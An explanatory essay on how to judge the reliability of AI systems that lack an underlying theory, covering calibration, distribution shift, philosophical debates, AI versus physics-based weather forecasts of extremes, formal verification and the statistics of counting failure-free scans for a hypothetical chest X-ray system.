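# Assessing the reliability of AI systems that lack an underlying theory, before and after deployment

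## What reliability, validity and drift mean

The reliability of a system is the probability that it works without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. Engineers routinely estimate it for pumps and aircraft. It is harder to estimate for AI because developers fit most modern AI systems to large collections of examples instead of writing them rule by rule, and no accepted theory explains why these systems work or where they will stop working. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a system for a hospital or a road, or to keep it running, therefore has to rely heavily on its observed performance, both before and after release.

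Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read 1,000 chest X-rays a week. For each scan, the system lists its findings and gives each one a probability. Before release, the developer validated the system by testing it on scans with known answers, and it got 5% of them wrong. The developer also claims that it misses a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung, on at most 1 scan in 10,000. The 5% includes errors of every kind, even false alarms and mistakes about minor findings, while the second figure includes only errors that could kill someone.

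### How a model gets its score

The X-ray system is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers collect training data, which are scans whose correct answers they know. A fitting program runs these scans through the network, compares the outputs with the answers, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, without anyone writing down what a collapsed lung looks like.

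A close fit to the training scans is little evidence that a model will work on new patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe the usual problem, which is overfitting. A model too flexible for the amount of data captures random noise, so on new patients it ranks risks less well and gives estimates that are too extreme. Developers therefore hold some scans back from training and test the finished model on them, which is how the 5% was measured.

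Every score depends on what counts as the right answer. For a scan, that answer is the outcome label, which doctors establish later, perhaps by biopsy or by following the patient for some years. A claim about missed findings has no definite meaning until the label is specified, because the choice of label can change the result a great deal. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading system on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system flagged 91.3% of the women whose cancer was found at the screening visit, but 54.1% of all the women whose cancer was found within 39 months. The lower figure includes cancers that the human readers missed, and probably some that were not yet visible on the image, so neither figure is simply the true one.

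Relying on a held-out score also means assuming that future cases will resemble the test cases. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) point out in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, assumes that the training data and the data met in use follow the same distribution. Roughly, the same kinds of case must turn up in the same proportions, with the same answers. To use invented numbers, suppose the X-ray system errs on 4% of scans from the radiology department and on 14% of scans that staff take at the bedside with a portable machine. If nine in ten test scans come from the department, its test error rate is 5%. In a hospital where four in ten scans come from the bedside, the same system errs on 8%, although its weights have not changed.

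### Failure, conditions and exposure

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given interval and under given conditions. A companion entry, on reliability as a measure, expresses this ability as a probability. Anyone who uses either definition to make a claim has to specify what counts as a failure, which conditions apply and how the interval is measured.

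*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts both wrong outputs and unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorized action or a breach of privacy, as failures. Under its definition, a generative system succeeds if it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. This rule is sensible, but a workable definition of failure also has to limit how many cases the system can hand over. Without a limit, a useless X-ray system that referred every scan to a radiologist would count as perfectly reliable.

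A system's operating conditions are the range of inputs and circumstances it meets in use, and how often each occurs. For a pump, these include temperature and load. For a fitted model, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) adds the environment defined by the training data, so an object absent from those data is outside the conditions the developers built the system for.

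The interval can be measured by use instead of clock time. Hong and colleagues suggest miles driven for a self-driving car and the number of calls for an algorithm. Each call, or each scan in the X-ray case, is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the system has to act. The exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, and calculating a failure rate requires both the count and the exposure. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, Hong and colleagues found 72 incidents related to reliability, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. These incidents show that AI systems fail and sometimes hurt people, but not how often, because the reports don't record how much the systems were used. By contrast, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic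 error per billion flight hours. This target includes both the event and the exposure, so evidence can count for or against a system meeting it.

Some AI standards define reliability more loosely. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes the international vocabulary for AI, which defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The draft then adds a "reliability level", which restores the requirement of failure-free operation for a given period under given conditions. An assessor can test a system only against this stricter definition.

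### Accuracy, calibration and real-world validity

Average accuracy is a different quantity. An error rate of 5% means about 50 wrong readings a week, while the developer's claim allows roughly one dangerous miss every ten weeks. Both can be true only if no more than one error in 500 is a dangerous miss, and the error rate alone does not show whether this is the case.

An average also fails to show where errors occur. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six systems for driving a car, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, and another's depends on the fog. An operator could keep the first system off winding roads, and it might then be very reliable. For two of the six, neither feature yields a simple rule, so nobody knows what limit to set. This is why Rabanser and colleagues hold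 that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one reliable within its operating limits.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk of a disease, about 10 in 100 have it or develop it. A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models of ten-year heart-disease risk that other researchers had checked on 2 million British patients. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. The two models had nearly equal AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206.

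Rabanser and colleagues treat calibration as one component of reliability, which makes sense for software agents whose users decide whether to check the work based on the agent's stated confidence. It still helps to separate the two, because a system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but unreliable for most purposes.

Real-world validity is the degree to which measured performance holds for the people, places and times in which the system is used. NIST, the US standards agency, asks for something similar in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which says that accuracy measurements should come from test sets representative of expected use and show that results generalize beyond the training conditions. Validity can fail in part, as it did with Google's mammogram system. Kelly and colleagues installed the system at two London screening services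 in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care, and used a decision threshold set on data from 2016. It would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the 2016 threshold was no longer suitable.

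### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. For example, a hospital that buys a model built on data from another country may face distribution shift on the first day, and drift comes later as its patients and equipment change.

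Here x is an input, such as a scan, and y is its correct answer. The distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each pair. It factors as P(x) times P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, or as P(y) times P(x|y). The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as in the hospital with more bedside scans. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a real case. After a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, an unchanged commercial AI for breast screening recalled three times as many women as before. Resetting the AI's decision threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%.

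**The share of each answer changes.** In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the appearance of each disease, stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, gives the example of COVID-19, which raised the rate of pneumonia above what models fitted before 2020 had learned from. The effect on probabilities can be large. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of scans with pneumonia and 5% of scans without it. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 27% chance of having it. If 8% do, the chance is 61%. A model that still reports 27% is then badly calibrated, even though pneumonia looks the same on scans as before.

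**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and answers. *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on monitoring medical-imaging AI, gives the example of a model that predicts from chest X-rays which COVID-19 patients will die. A model fitted at the height of the pandemic may work well on patients from that time. As treatment improves, people survive lung damage that would have been fatal earlier, so the correct answer for the same image changes.

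Strictly, label shift also changes P(y|x), as the pneumonia figures show, but it is corrected differently from concept shift. An assessor who knows the new share of each disease can calculate the correction for label shift, because the old scans still show correctly what each disease looks like. After concept shift the old examples are misleading, and the assessor generally needs new outcome labels to find out by how much.

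In practice, the three kinds of shift tend to occur together. Patients X-rayed at the bedside are usually sicker, so an increase in bedside X-rays changes both the images and the share of dangerous findings. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that any of the three kinds can reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not identify the cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) notes that a light recalibration of the outputs often corrects for a change in disease frequency, but may make calibration much worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

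Terminology varies between authors. Rotalinti and colleagues call label shift "target drift", while *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) proposes "prevalence shift" for it and "annotation shift" for roughly what others call concept shift. Dombrowski and colleagues use "data drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution, whereas *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reserves the term for changes in the inputs. This last difference matters to a buyer because a product that monitors data drift in the narrower sense can miss a concept shift.

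### What an underlying theory would supply

Here, an underlying theory is a small set of assumptions that explains why a model's predictions hold and shows where they stop holding. Bridge engineers have such a theory in mechanics. For a steel beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries a load W at the middle of its span L, mechanics gives the greatest bending stress as WL/(4S), where S is calculated from the shape of the beam's cross-section. Laboratory tests give the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, about 250 million newtons per square metre for a common grade. With a span of 10 metres and an S of 0.002 cubic metres, the load limit is 200,000 newtons, the weight of about 20 tonnes, before the engineer subtracts the beam's own weight and a safety margin.

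The formula gives this result without anyone having to break a bridge, and it also covers beams that nobody has built yet. Doubling the span, for example, halves the permitted load. The formula applies only if the steel springs back when the load is removed and the beam does not buckle sideways, so an engineer who sees either condition failing knows to stop trusting the number.

A neural network offers no such calculation. Its developers can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but they have no short set of assumptions from which to derive which scans it will misread, or how its error rate will change on a new machine. Zhou and colleagues add that general-purpose AI lacks even a specification to verify the system against. The limits have to be found by trial. When Kelly and colleagues counted recalls by equipment, they found that the Google system recalled 6.3% of women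 imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. Whether such counting can ever be enough without a theory is in dispute.

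## Whether reliability can be judged without a theory

Estimating future errors from a count of past errors requires assumptions. The main philosophical objection to relying on counts is that nobody can write down the assumptions behind a neural network. Scorzato (2024) sets out this objection in detail in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. He accepts that networks often predict very well, but asks what justifies assigning an error rate to predictions that nobody has checked yet.

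### Why an error estimate needs assumptions

Scorzato starts from the traditional distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainties. An uncertainty is statistical if analysts know its probability distribution, and systematic otherwise. Suppose the developer of the X-ray system draws 2,000 scans at random and finds 100 errors, or 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), about half a percentage point, so the error rate among all the scans in the pool probably lies between 4% and 6%. That range covers only the statistical uncertainty. If the doctor who labelled the scans tends to overlook small collapsed lungs, the 5% is also wrong by an unknown amount, and labelling 20,000 more scans in the same way won't reveal it. An assessor can estimate a systematic uncertainty only by making a further assumption, such as that a second doctor's labels are better.

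Errors have four sources. The measurements, including the labels, may be wrong. The model may misdescribe the phenomenon. Scientists may have to approximate the model to calculate anything from it. Fitting may give the parameters the wrong values, because the data are few or noisy or because the fitting program stops at a poor solution. Approximation is a problem for some physical theories but not for neural networks, which can be calculated directly. Otherwise, Scorzato finds that networks differ from scientific theories only in degree, because they have vastly more parameters to fit.

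The next step in the argument is that more than one model always fits the data. Suppose three measurements give y = 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The line y = x fits them and predicts 4 at x = 4. But the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 it gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number. Further measurements would rule out these curves but leave infinitely many others. Anyone confident that the answer is 4 is assuming something the three points cannot establish, such as that the relation is a straight line.

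The same holds for a test score, because past data cannot guarantee that future cases will resemble the test cases. Scorzato points out that Newton's laws passed every test for more than two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.

Physicists still manage to state how uncertain their predictions are. In Scorzato's account, they can do so because they roughly agree on which rival models deserve consideration. In Bayesian terms, the probability of an outcome y is a weighted average over a class C of models:

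P(y | data) = Σ P(y | M) × P(M | data), summed over every model M in C.

Bayes' rule supplies the weights P(M | data), but someone has to choose C. In the example above, if C contains only straight lines, the answer is certainly 4. If C also contains the curves, the answer depends entirely on how plausible each value of c seemed beforehand. In an established science, C consists of the state-of-the-art theories, which Scorzato defines as those offering the best available compromises between simplicity and accuracy. The standard theorems showing that prior opinions stop mattering with enough data do not apply when a model has about as many adjustable numbers as there are data points, and networks often have more. Extensions of the theorems exist, but they rely on strong assumptions, such as most of the numbers being close to zero.

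### Why networks are the hard case

An assessor has to state a model's assumptions, meaning everything needed to reproduce its predictions, before judging which other models are reasonable rivals to it. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, a list of the factors is enough because the data then determine the weights. A neural network's predictions can also depend on the random starting values of its weights and on details of the training program. Researchers have not found a short set of rules under which these details stop affecting the predictions, and networks with equal test scores may behave differently in use, a problem known as underspecification.

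Adversarial examples are further evidence of this sensitivity. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them, often assigning the wrong label a confidence above 99%. A complete statement of a network's assumptions therefore has to include all its weights, which may number in the billions. Nobody knows which other settings of those weights belong in C.

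A network's domain of application is also hard to specify. The beam formula applies if the steel springs back and the beam does not buckle, and an engineer can measure both. The developers of a network let the fitting program find useful features in the data, so they do not know which features would mark the edge of its domain. They can specify "adult chest X-rays from these three machines", but this describes where the scans came from. The network may still do badly on a scan from one of those machines because of something in the image, and it may do well on scans from a fourth.

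Scorzato concludes that the more complex a model's assumptions are, the less plausible any assessment of its reliability is. He grants that for most tasks that networks perform, no simpler model exists to replace them. He also makes an exception for outputs that someone checks by independent means. If a network proposes candidate drugs and a laboratory tests each one, the reliability of the result depends on the laboratory tests, and the network only speeds up the search. This exception covers only part of the X-ray case, because a radiologist who reviews every scan the system flags will catch its false alarms but not the collapsed lungs on scans it passed as normal. Scorzato excludes from the exception any use in which the number of missed cases matters.

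His argument is weaker against an assessor who needs only an error rate for a known set of cases. If a hospital draws a random sample of 2,000 scans from last month and obtains trustworthy labels for them, it can estimate that month's error rate by counting the errors, without knowing how the network works or considering the class of rival models. That class becomes relevant when the hospital applies the estimate to next month or to a new building, or when the failure in question is so rare that the sample contains no examples of it.

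### Good records and drug trials

Some philosophers hold that a good record, properly obtained, is enough to justify believing a system's outputs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls his version computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time, even if nobody has traced the calculation. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied the same idea to computer simulations, which also involve too many steps for a person to follow.

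*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) classifies this view as frequentist, which suggests that the record itself is what counts. Durán, however, defines reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. He treats past successes as evidence of this tendency but also asks for other evidence, including sound technical practice, links to established science and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by other people, for instance through replication.

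Durán's main example shows why he wants more than accuracy. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network separated the groups with an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán replies that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the classifier doesn't take into account. He also discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark came close to the local doctors'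 judgment, so an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

Both examples support Scorzato as much as Durán. The record looked good in each case, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. When Durán demands links to established science, he is in effect demanding part of the missing theory. He also admits that he has no general way to weigh one kind of evidence against another. "True most of the time" is also a low standard for safety. The X-ray system's 5% error rate meets it easily, however often the system misses something dangerous. Reliabilism may justify a doctor's belief in a typical reading, but it doesn't give the hospital the rate of dangerous misses.

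In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher of medicine, argues on more practical grounds that medicine should judge AI systems as it judges drugs, by careful empirical validation in a specific task, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. Medicine accepts drugs like these because they demonstrably help patients.

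A controlled trial can measure the benefit of a drug or an AI X-ray system without any knowledge of the mechanism. The comparison between the two becomes less convincing after the trial. A lithium tablet contains the same substance as it did ten years ago, but a developer may replace a model's weights several times a year, and the trial tested only one version.

Freezing the weights would solve only part of the problem, because an AI system's inputs can change faster than the body chemistry a drug acts on. The images an X-ray system receives can change overnight when a technician updates a scanner. The mammography upgrade described earlier tripled an AI's recall rate although the AI had not changed. Antibiotics are a closer parallel than lithium, because bacteria evolve resistance to a molecule that stays the same. Laboratories therefore keep testing for resistance instead of relying on the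 original trial.

Drug developers also have a good deal of theory even when they do not know a drug's mechanism. They know what the molecule is, how the body absorbs and clears it, and how its effect varies with the dose. Nobody has a comparable account of how a network's error rate varies with the properties of a scan. Drug trials are also usually too small to detect a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000, so such harms tend to emerge after approval. The analogy therefore supports approving one fixed version for one stated use and monitoring it afterwards, but not treating the approval as evidence about rare failures or later versions.

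### Whether any learning is free of theory

Another reply is that no learned model is free of theory, so the problem rests on a false contrast. The philosopher Mel Andrews argues in *The Devil in the Data* that machine learning in science depends on theoretical assumptions just as older statistical methods do. Scorzato agrees and calls prediction without assumptions an illusion.

The no-free-lunch theorems give this point a mathematical form. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who tries to predict each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. A learning algorithm is any rule that turns the record so far into a prediction. There are seven possible records (one empty, two of one day and four of two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. Each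 rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, each rule has an expected error of (0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1)/8 = ½, the same as guessing, so a rule that predicts tomorrow will resemble today does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject a literal reading of this result, which would make every test record worthless. Their reason is that treating all sequences as equally likely already assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Still, no algorithm can learn from data alone, since each has to favour some patterns over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take this preference as a second input. The user supplies both data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, and mathematicians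 can then prove that the algorithm performs well relative to that set.

Such a proof may usefully show that a fitted rule is nearly as good as the best one in the set, but only for cases from the same distribution as the data. It does not show that the best rule is good enough for a hospital, or what will happen on a new scanner. So the claim that networks embody assumptions is correct, but it does not answer Scorzato's complaint that nobody can state those assumptions in a form that an assessor can check.

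### What the emerging theory of deep learning predicts

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026, revised November 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that researchers are beginning to build the missing theory. They acknowledge that deep networks perform better on new data than classical learning theory can explain. But they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can record every weight at every step of training. They call the new field "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe large systems using a few summary quantities.

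It predicts sharpness, the greatest curvature of the error surface that the fitting program descends. Suppose that along one direction the error is λw²/2, where w is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. With a learning rate η, which sets the step size, each step changes w to w − ηλw, or (1 − ηλ)w. The distance shrinks only if λ is less than 2/η. Above that value, the program overshoots further with each step. When researchers train typical networks on the whole data set at each step, the sharpness rises and then settles near 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Theorists can now explain in some detail why it stays there. They can also predict how to adjust the learning rate as networks get wider, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.

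The predicted quantity closest to reliability is test loss, the average penalty for errors on held-out data. Within a family of networks, it falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computation used for training. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.8. Developers have to measure the exponent because no one can yet derive it reliably from theory for realistic cases. Like the X-ray system's 5% error rate, test loss is an average, so it does not show how often serious failures occur.

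Neither the quantities that Simon and colleagues discuss nor their ten open problems include a failure rate in use. The problems concern topics such as the structure of natural data, the choice of training method and the similarity of the features that different networks learn. The field's stated preference is for accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, whereas a claim about collapsed lungs concerns rare cases. Simon and colleagues do want a mature theory to specify where it breaks down and to support AI safety. If such a theory is developed, assessors may be able to calculate some limits that they now have to find by trial.

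### Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much a theory matters, because systems with and without one do the same job. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to both record storms and ordinary ones. Learned models fit patterns in past weather. Their training data usually start in 1979 and come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. If the lack of a theory limits learned models, the effect should be clearest in unprecedented weather.

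In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made strong storms unprecedented for the learned weather model FourCastNet by removing them from its training data, which covered 1979–2015. They removed every sample in which the air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all strong storms kept. Two more versions lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five data sets, for a total of 25.

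They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full-data models reached a pressure below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5. Models trained without any strong tropical storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days. The other storms showed the same pattern. Models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the full-data ones, so having less data did not cause the failure.

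However, the models without strong storms scored about as well as the others on standard measures of global and tropical accuracy. Those scores would have given no reason to avoid the versions that failed, and nothing in the failed forecasts indicated a problem. This strongly supports Scorzato's worry about extending a record, although the evidence comes from one model and one kind of event.

The failure was also only partial when the models had seen similar storms elsewhere. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that such storms would intensify, and matched the full-data models on 3 of 13 storms. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was as low. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the storms get their energy. Tropical cyclones draw it from rising moist air, while storms at higher latitudes draw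 it from temperature contrasts. They needed a theory of storms to explain which training examples were relevant. FourCastNet had apparently not learned one of the basic laws, since even the full-data models got the balance between pressure and wind wrong near the centre of a storm.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from real weather in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. In ordinary weather, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, the leading physics-based model, at most lead times, but HRES did better on the records at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

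Later papers attribute much of this result to the method of comparison. The learned models in that study give a single value, and developers trained them to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 42°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. The average is 37.2°C, so a perfect forecaster who has to report the average will not predict a record, and will be 4.8 degrees too low if one occurs. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it can produce a forecast of 42°C.

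A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the leading physics-based one for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, the two learned models. The learned models also did better when checked against weather station observations. Routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of such records to 9–16%, but its probabilities for records remained less accurate than those of the learned models.

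*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles for the same year. In forecasts two days ahead, all four scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat, by a measure that combines the probability and the severity of a record. They also did better on record cold. Results for wind were mixed, and GenCast-mini, a small model, scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

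Some of these advantages are less impressive than they look. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred, so it had mainly become better at avoiding false alarms. The results also depended on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the starting fields of HRES forecasts, three of the four learned models generally fell behind on heat records, though they mostly regained the lead for heat far beyond the record. The two papers also disagree on whether the physics-based ensemble forecasts extreme heat too rarely or too often. Wessel and colleagues, using the HRES fields, found that heat records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the ensemble forecast, while Van Velthoven and colleagues, using ERA5, found that it forecast the most extreme heat about eight times too often.

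Other recent work also favours the learned models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to single-value forecasts from each model and finds GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that, for 178 tropical cyclones, two operational learned models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near the cyclones than across the globe. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use a learned model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its storm track forecasts are as useful as those the best global models make at least a day later.

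Some learned models can therefore forecast beyond the historical record, and a system with a theory is not always more accurate. These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who removed the strongest tropical storms anywhere in the world from the training data. A heat record in one place, by contrast, may resemble weather elsewhere in the model's training data.

Weather researchers could also establish all this by counting, because they learn the outcome of every forecast within days and have decades of archives. But Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 observations of heat more than two standard deviations beyond the old record. With so few cases, a count is weak evidence about either kind of model. The physical equations still give some reason to trust forecasts of such heat, while a learned model has no equivalent. Few hospitals can check predictions as easily as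 weather services can, because some patient outcomes take years to become known.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried, so it does not rely on counting. Suppose a tiny network calculates the score 3 × max(0, a − b) − 0.5 from two numbers, a and b, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, then a − b is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the score is between 0.1 and 1.0. The network therefore raises an alarm for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. In a large network, ranges calculated in this simple way soon become too wide to be useful, and exact methods can take impractically long.

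Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method in *Reluplex* (2017) to verify experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The inputs were a few measurable quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed, so the researchers could state requirements precisely. One requirement was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved that most of the networks met this requirement throughout a specified range of inputs.

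The corresponding requirement for the X-ray system is that it report a collapsed lung on every scan that shows one. To prove that it does, someone would first have to define "shows a collapsed lung" in terms of pixel values, which nobody can do. Simon and colleagues make the same point about telling cats from dogs, and note that people invented deep learning because such rules are hard to write.

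Developers can instead try to prove local robustness, which means that no change of up to a small amount ε in each pixel of a particular scan, adversarial or not, will alter the reading. A new scanner may change many pixels by more than ε, so the proof may not cover its images. The proof also does not show that the original reading was correct, and a network that called every scan normal would pass. Even a complete proof would concern only the relation between pixels and outputs, so the hospital still needs outcome labels to check whether the readings are true of patients.

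## Stating a reliability claim and counting the evidence it needs

Without a proof, the evidence for the X-ray system has to come mainly from counting its misses. The developer's claim of at most one dangerous miss in 10,000 scans is still too vague to support such a count. Two careful assessors could count the misses in the same year of scans and reach different totals, because the claim doesn't define which findings are dangerous, who decides whether one was present, or what counts as missing it.

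### Writing a claim that a test can contradict

A hospital could test the claim that, during the next twelve months, version 3.2 of the system will miss a dangerous finding on at most 1 in 10,000 chest X-rays of adults from the hospital's three current machines. A finding is dangerous if it is on an agreed list, and the system misses it if it gives it a probability below 10%. Two radiologists who can see the patient's later records decide whether the finding was present.

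Each part of the claim removes an excuse the developer could otherwise make. Without a version number, the developer can say of any miss that the latest version would have caught it, and without the list of machines, the developer can blame unsuitable equipment. The claim needs a cutoff because the system gives every finding a probability, and a busy doctor may ignore a collapsed lung listed at 2%. It also needs a limit on false alarms, for the same reason it needs a limit on referrals to a radiologist.

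The unit of exposure should match the way the system can do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for one that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For flight controls, they see a case for a rate per flight instead of per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

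For the X-ray system, a scan with a dangerous finding may be a better unit than a scan of any kind. If 1 scan in 100 shows such a finding, a limit of 1 dangerous miss per 10,000 scans allows the system to miss 1 in 100 of them. In an emergency department where 1 scan in 20 shows one, the same system would make 5 dangerous misses per 10,000 scans, exceeding the limit even though it had not become worse at reading scans.

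The permitted failure rate should follow from how much harm people are willing to accept. At 1,000 scans a week, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about five dangerous misses a year. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That figure covers a single system, which is likely to be one of many on each aircraft.

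### Counting scans without a miss

Let p be the probability of a dangerous miss on any one scan. Assume that p stays constant and that the scans are independent, so that a miss on one makes a miss on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of reading n scans without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a run so long that a system that breaks the claim would probably not complete it. For 95% confidence, the chance of completing it must be at most 5%. In general, (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − confidence, and taking logarithms gives

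n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 1/10,000 and 95% confidence, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 29,960 scans, which takes the hospital 30 weeks. For 99% confidence, it is about 46,050 scans.

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n scans without a miss, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the developer tested 2,000 scans and found no dangerous misses among the errors, the test would support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 670.

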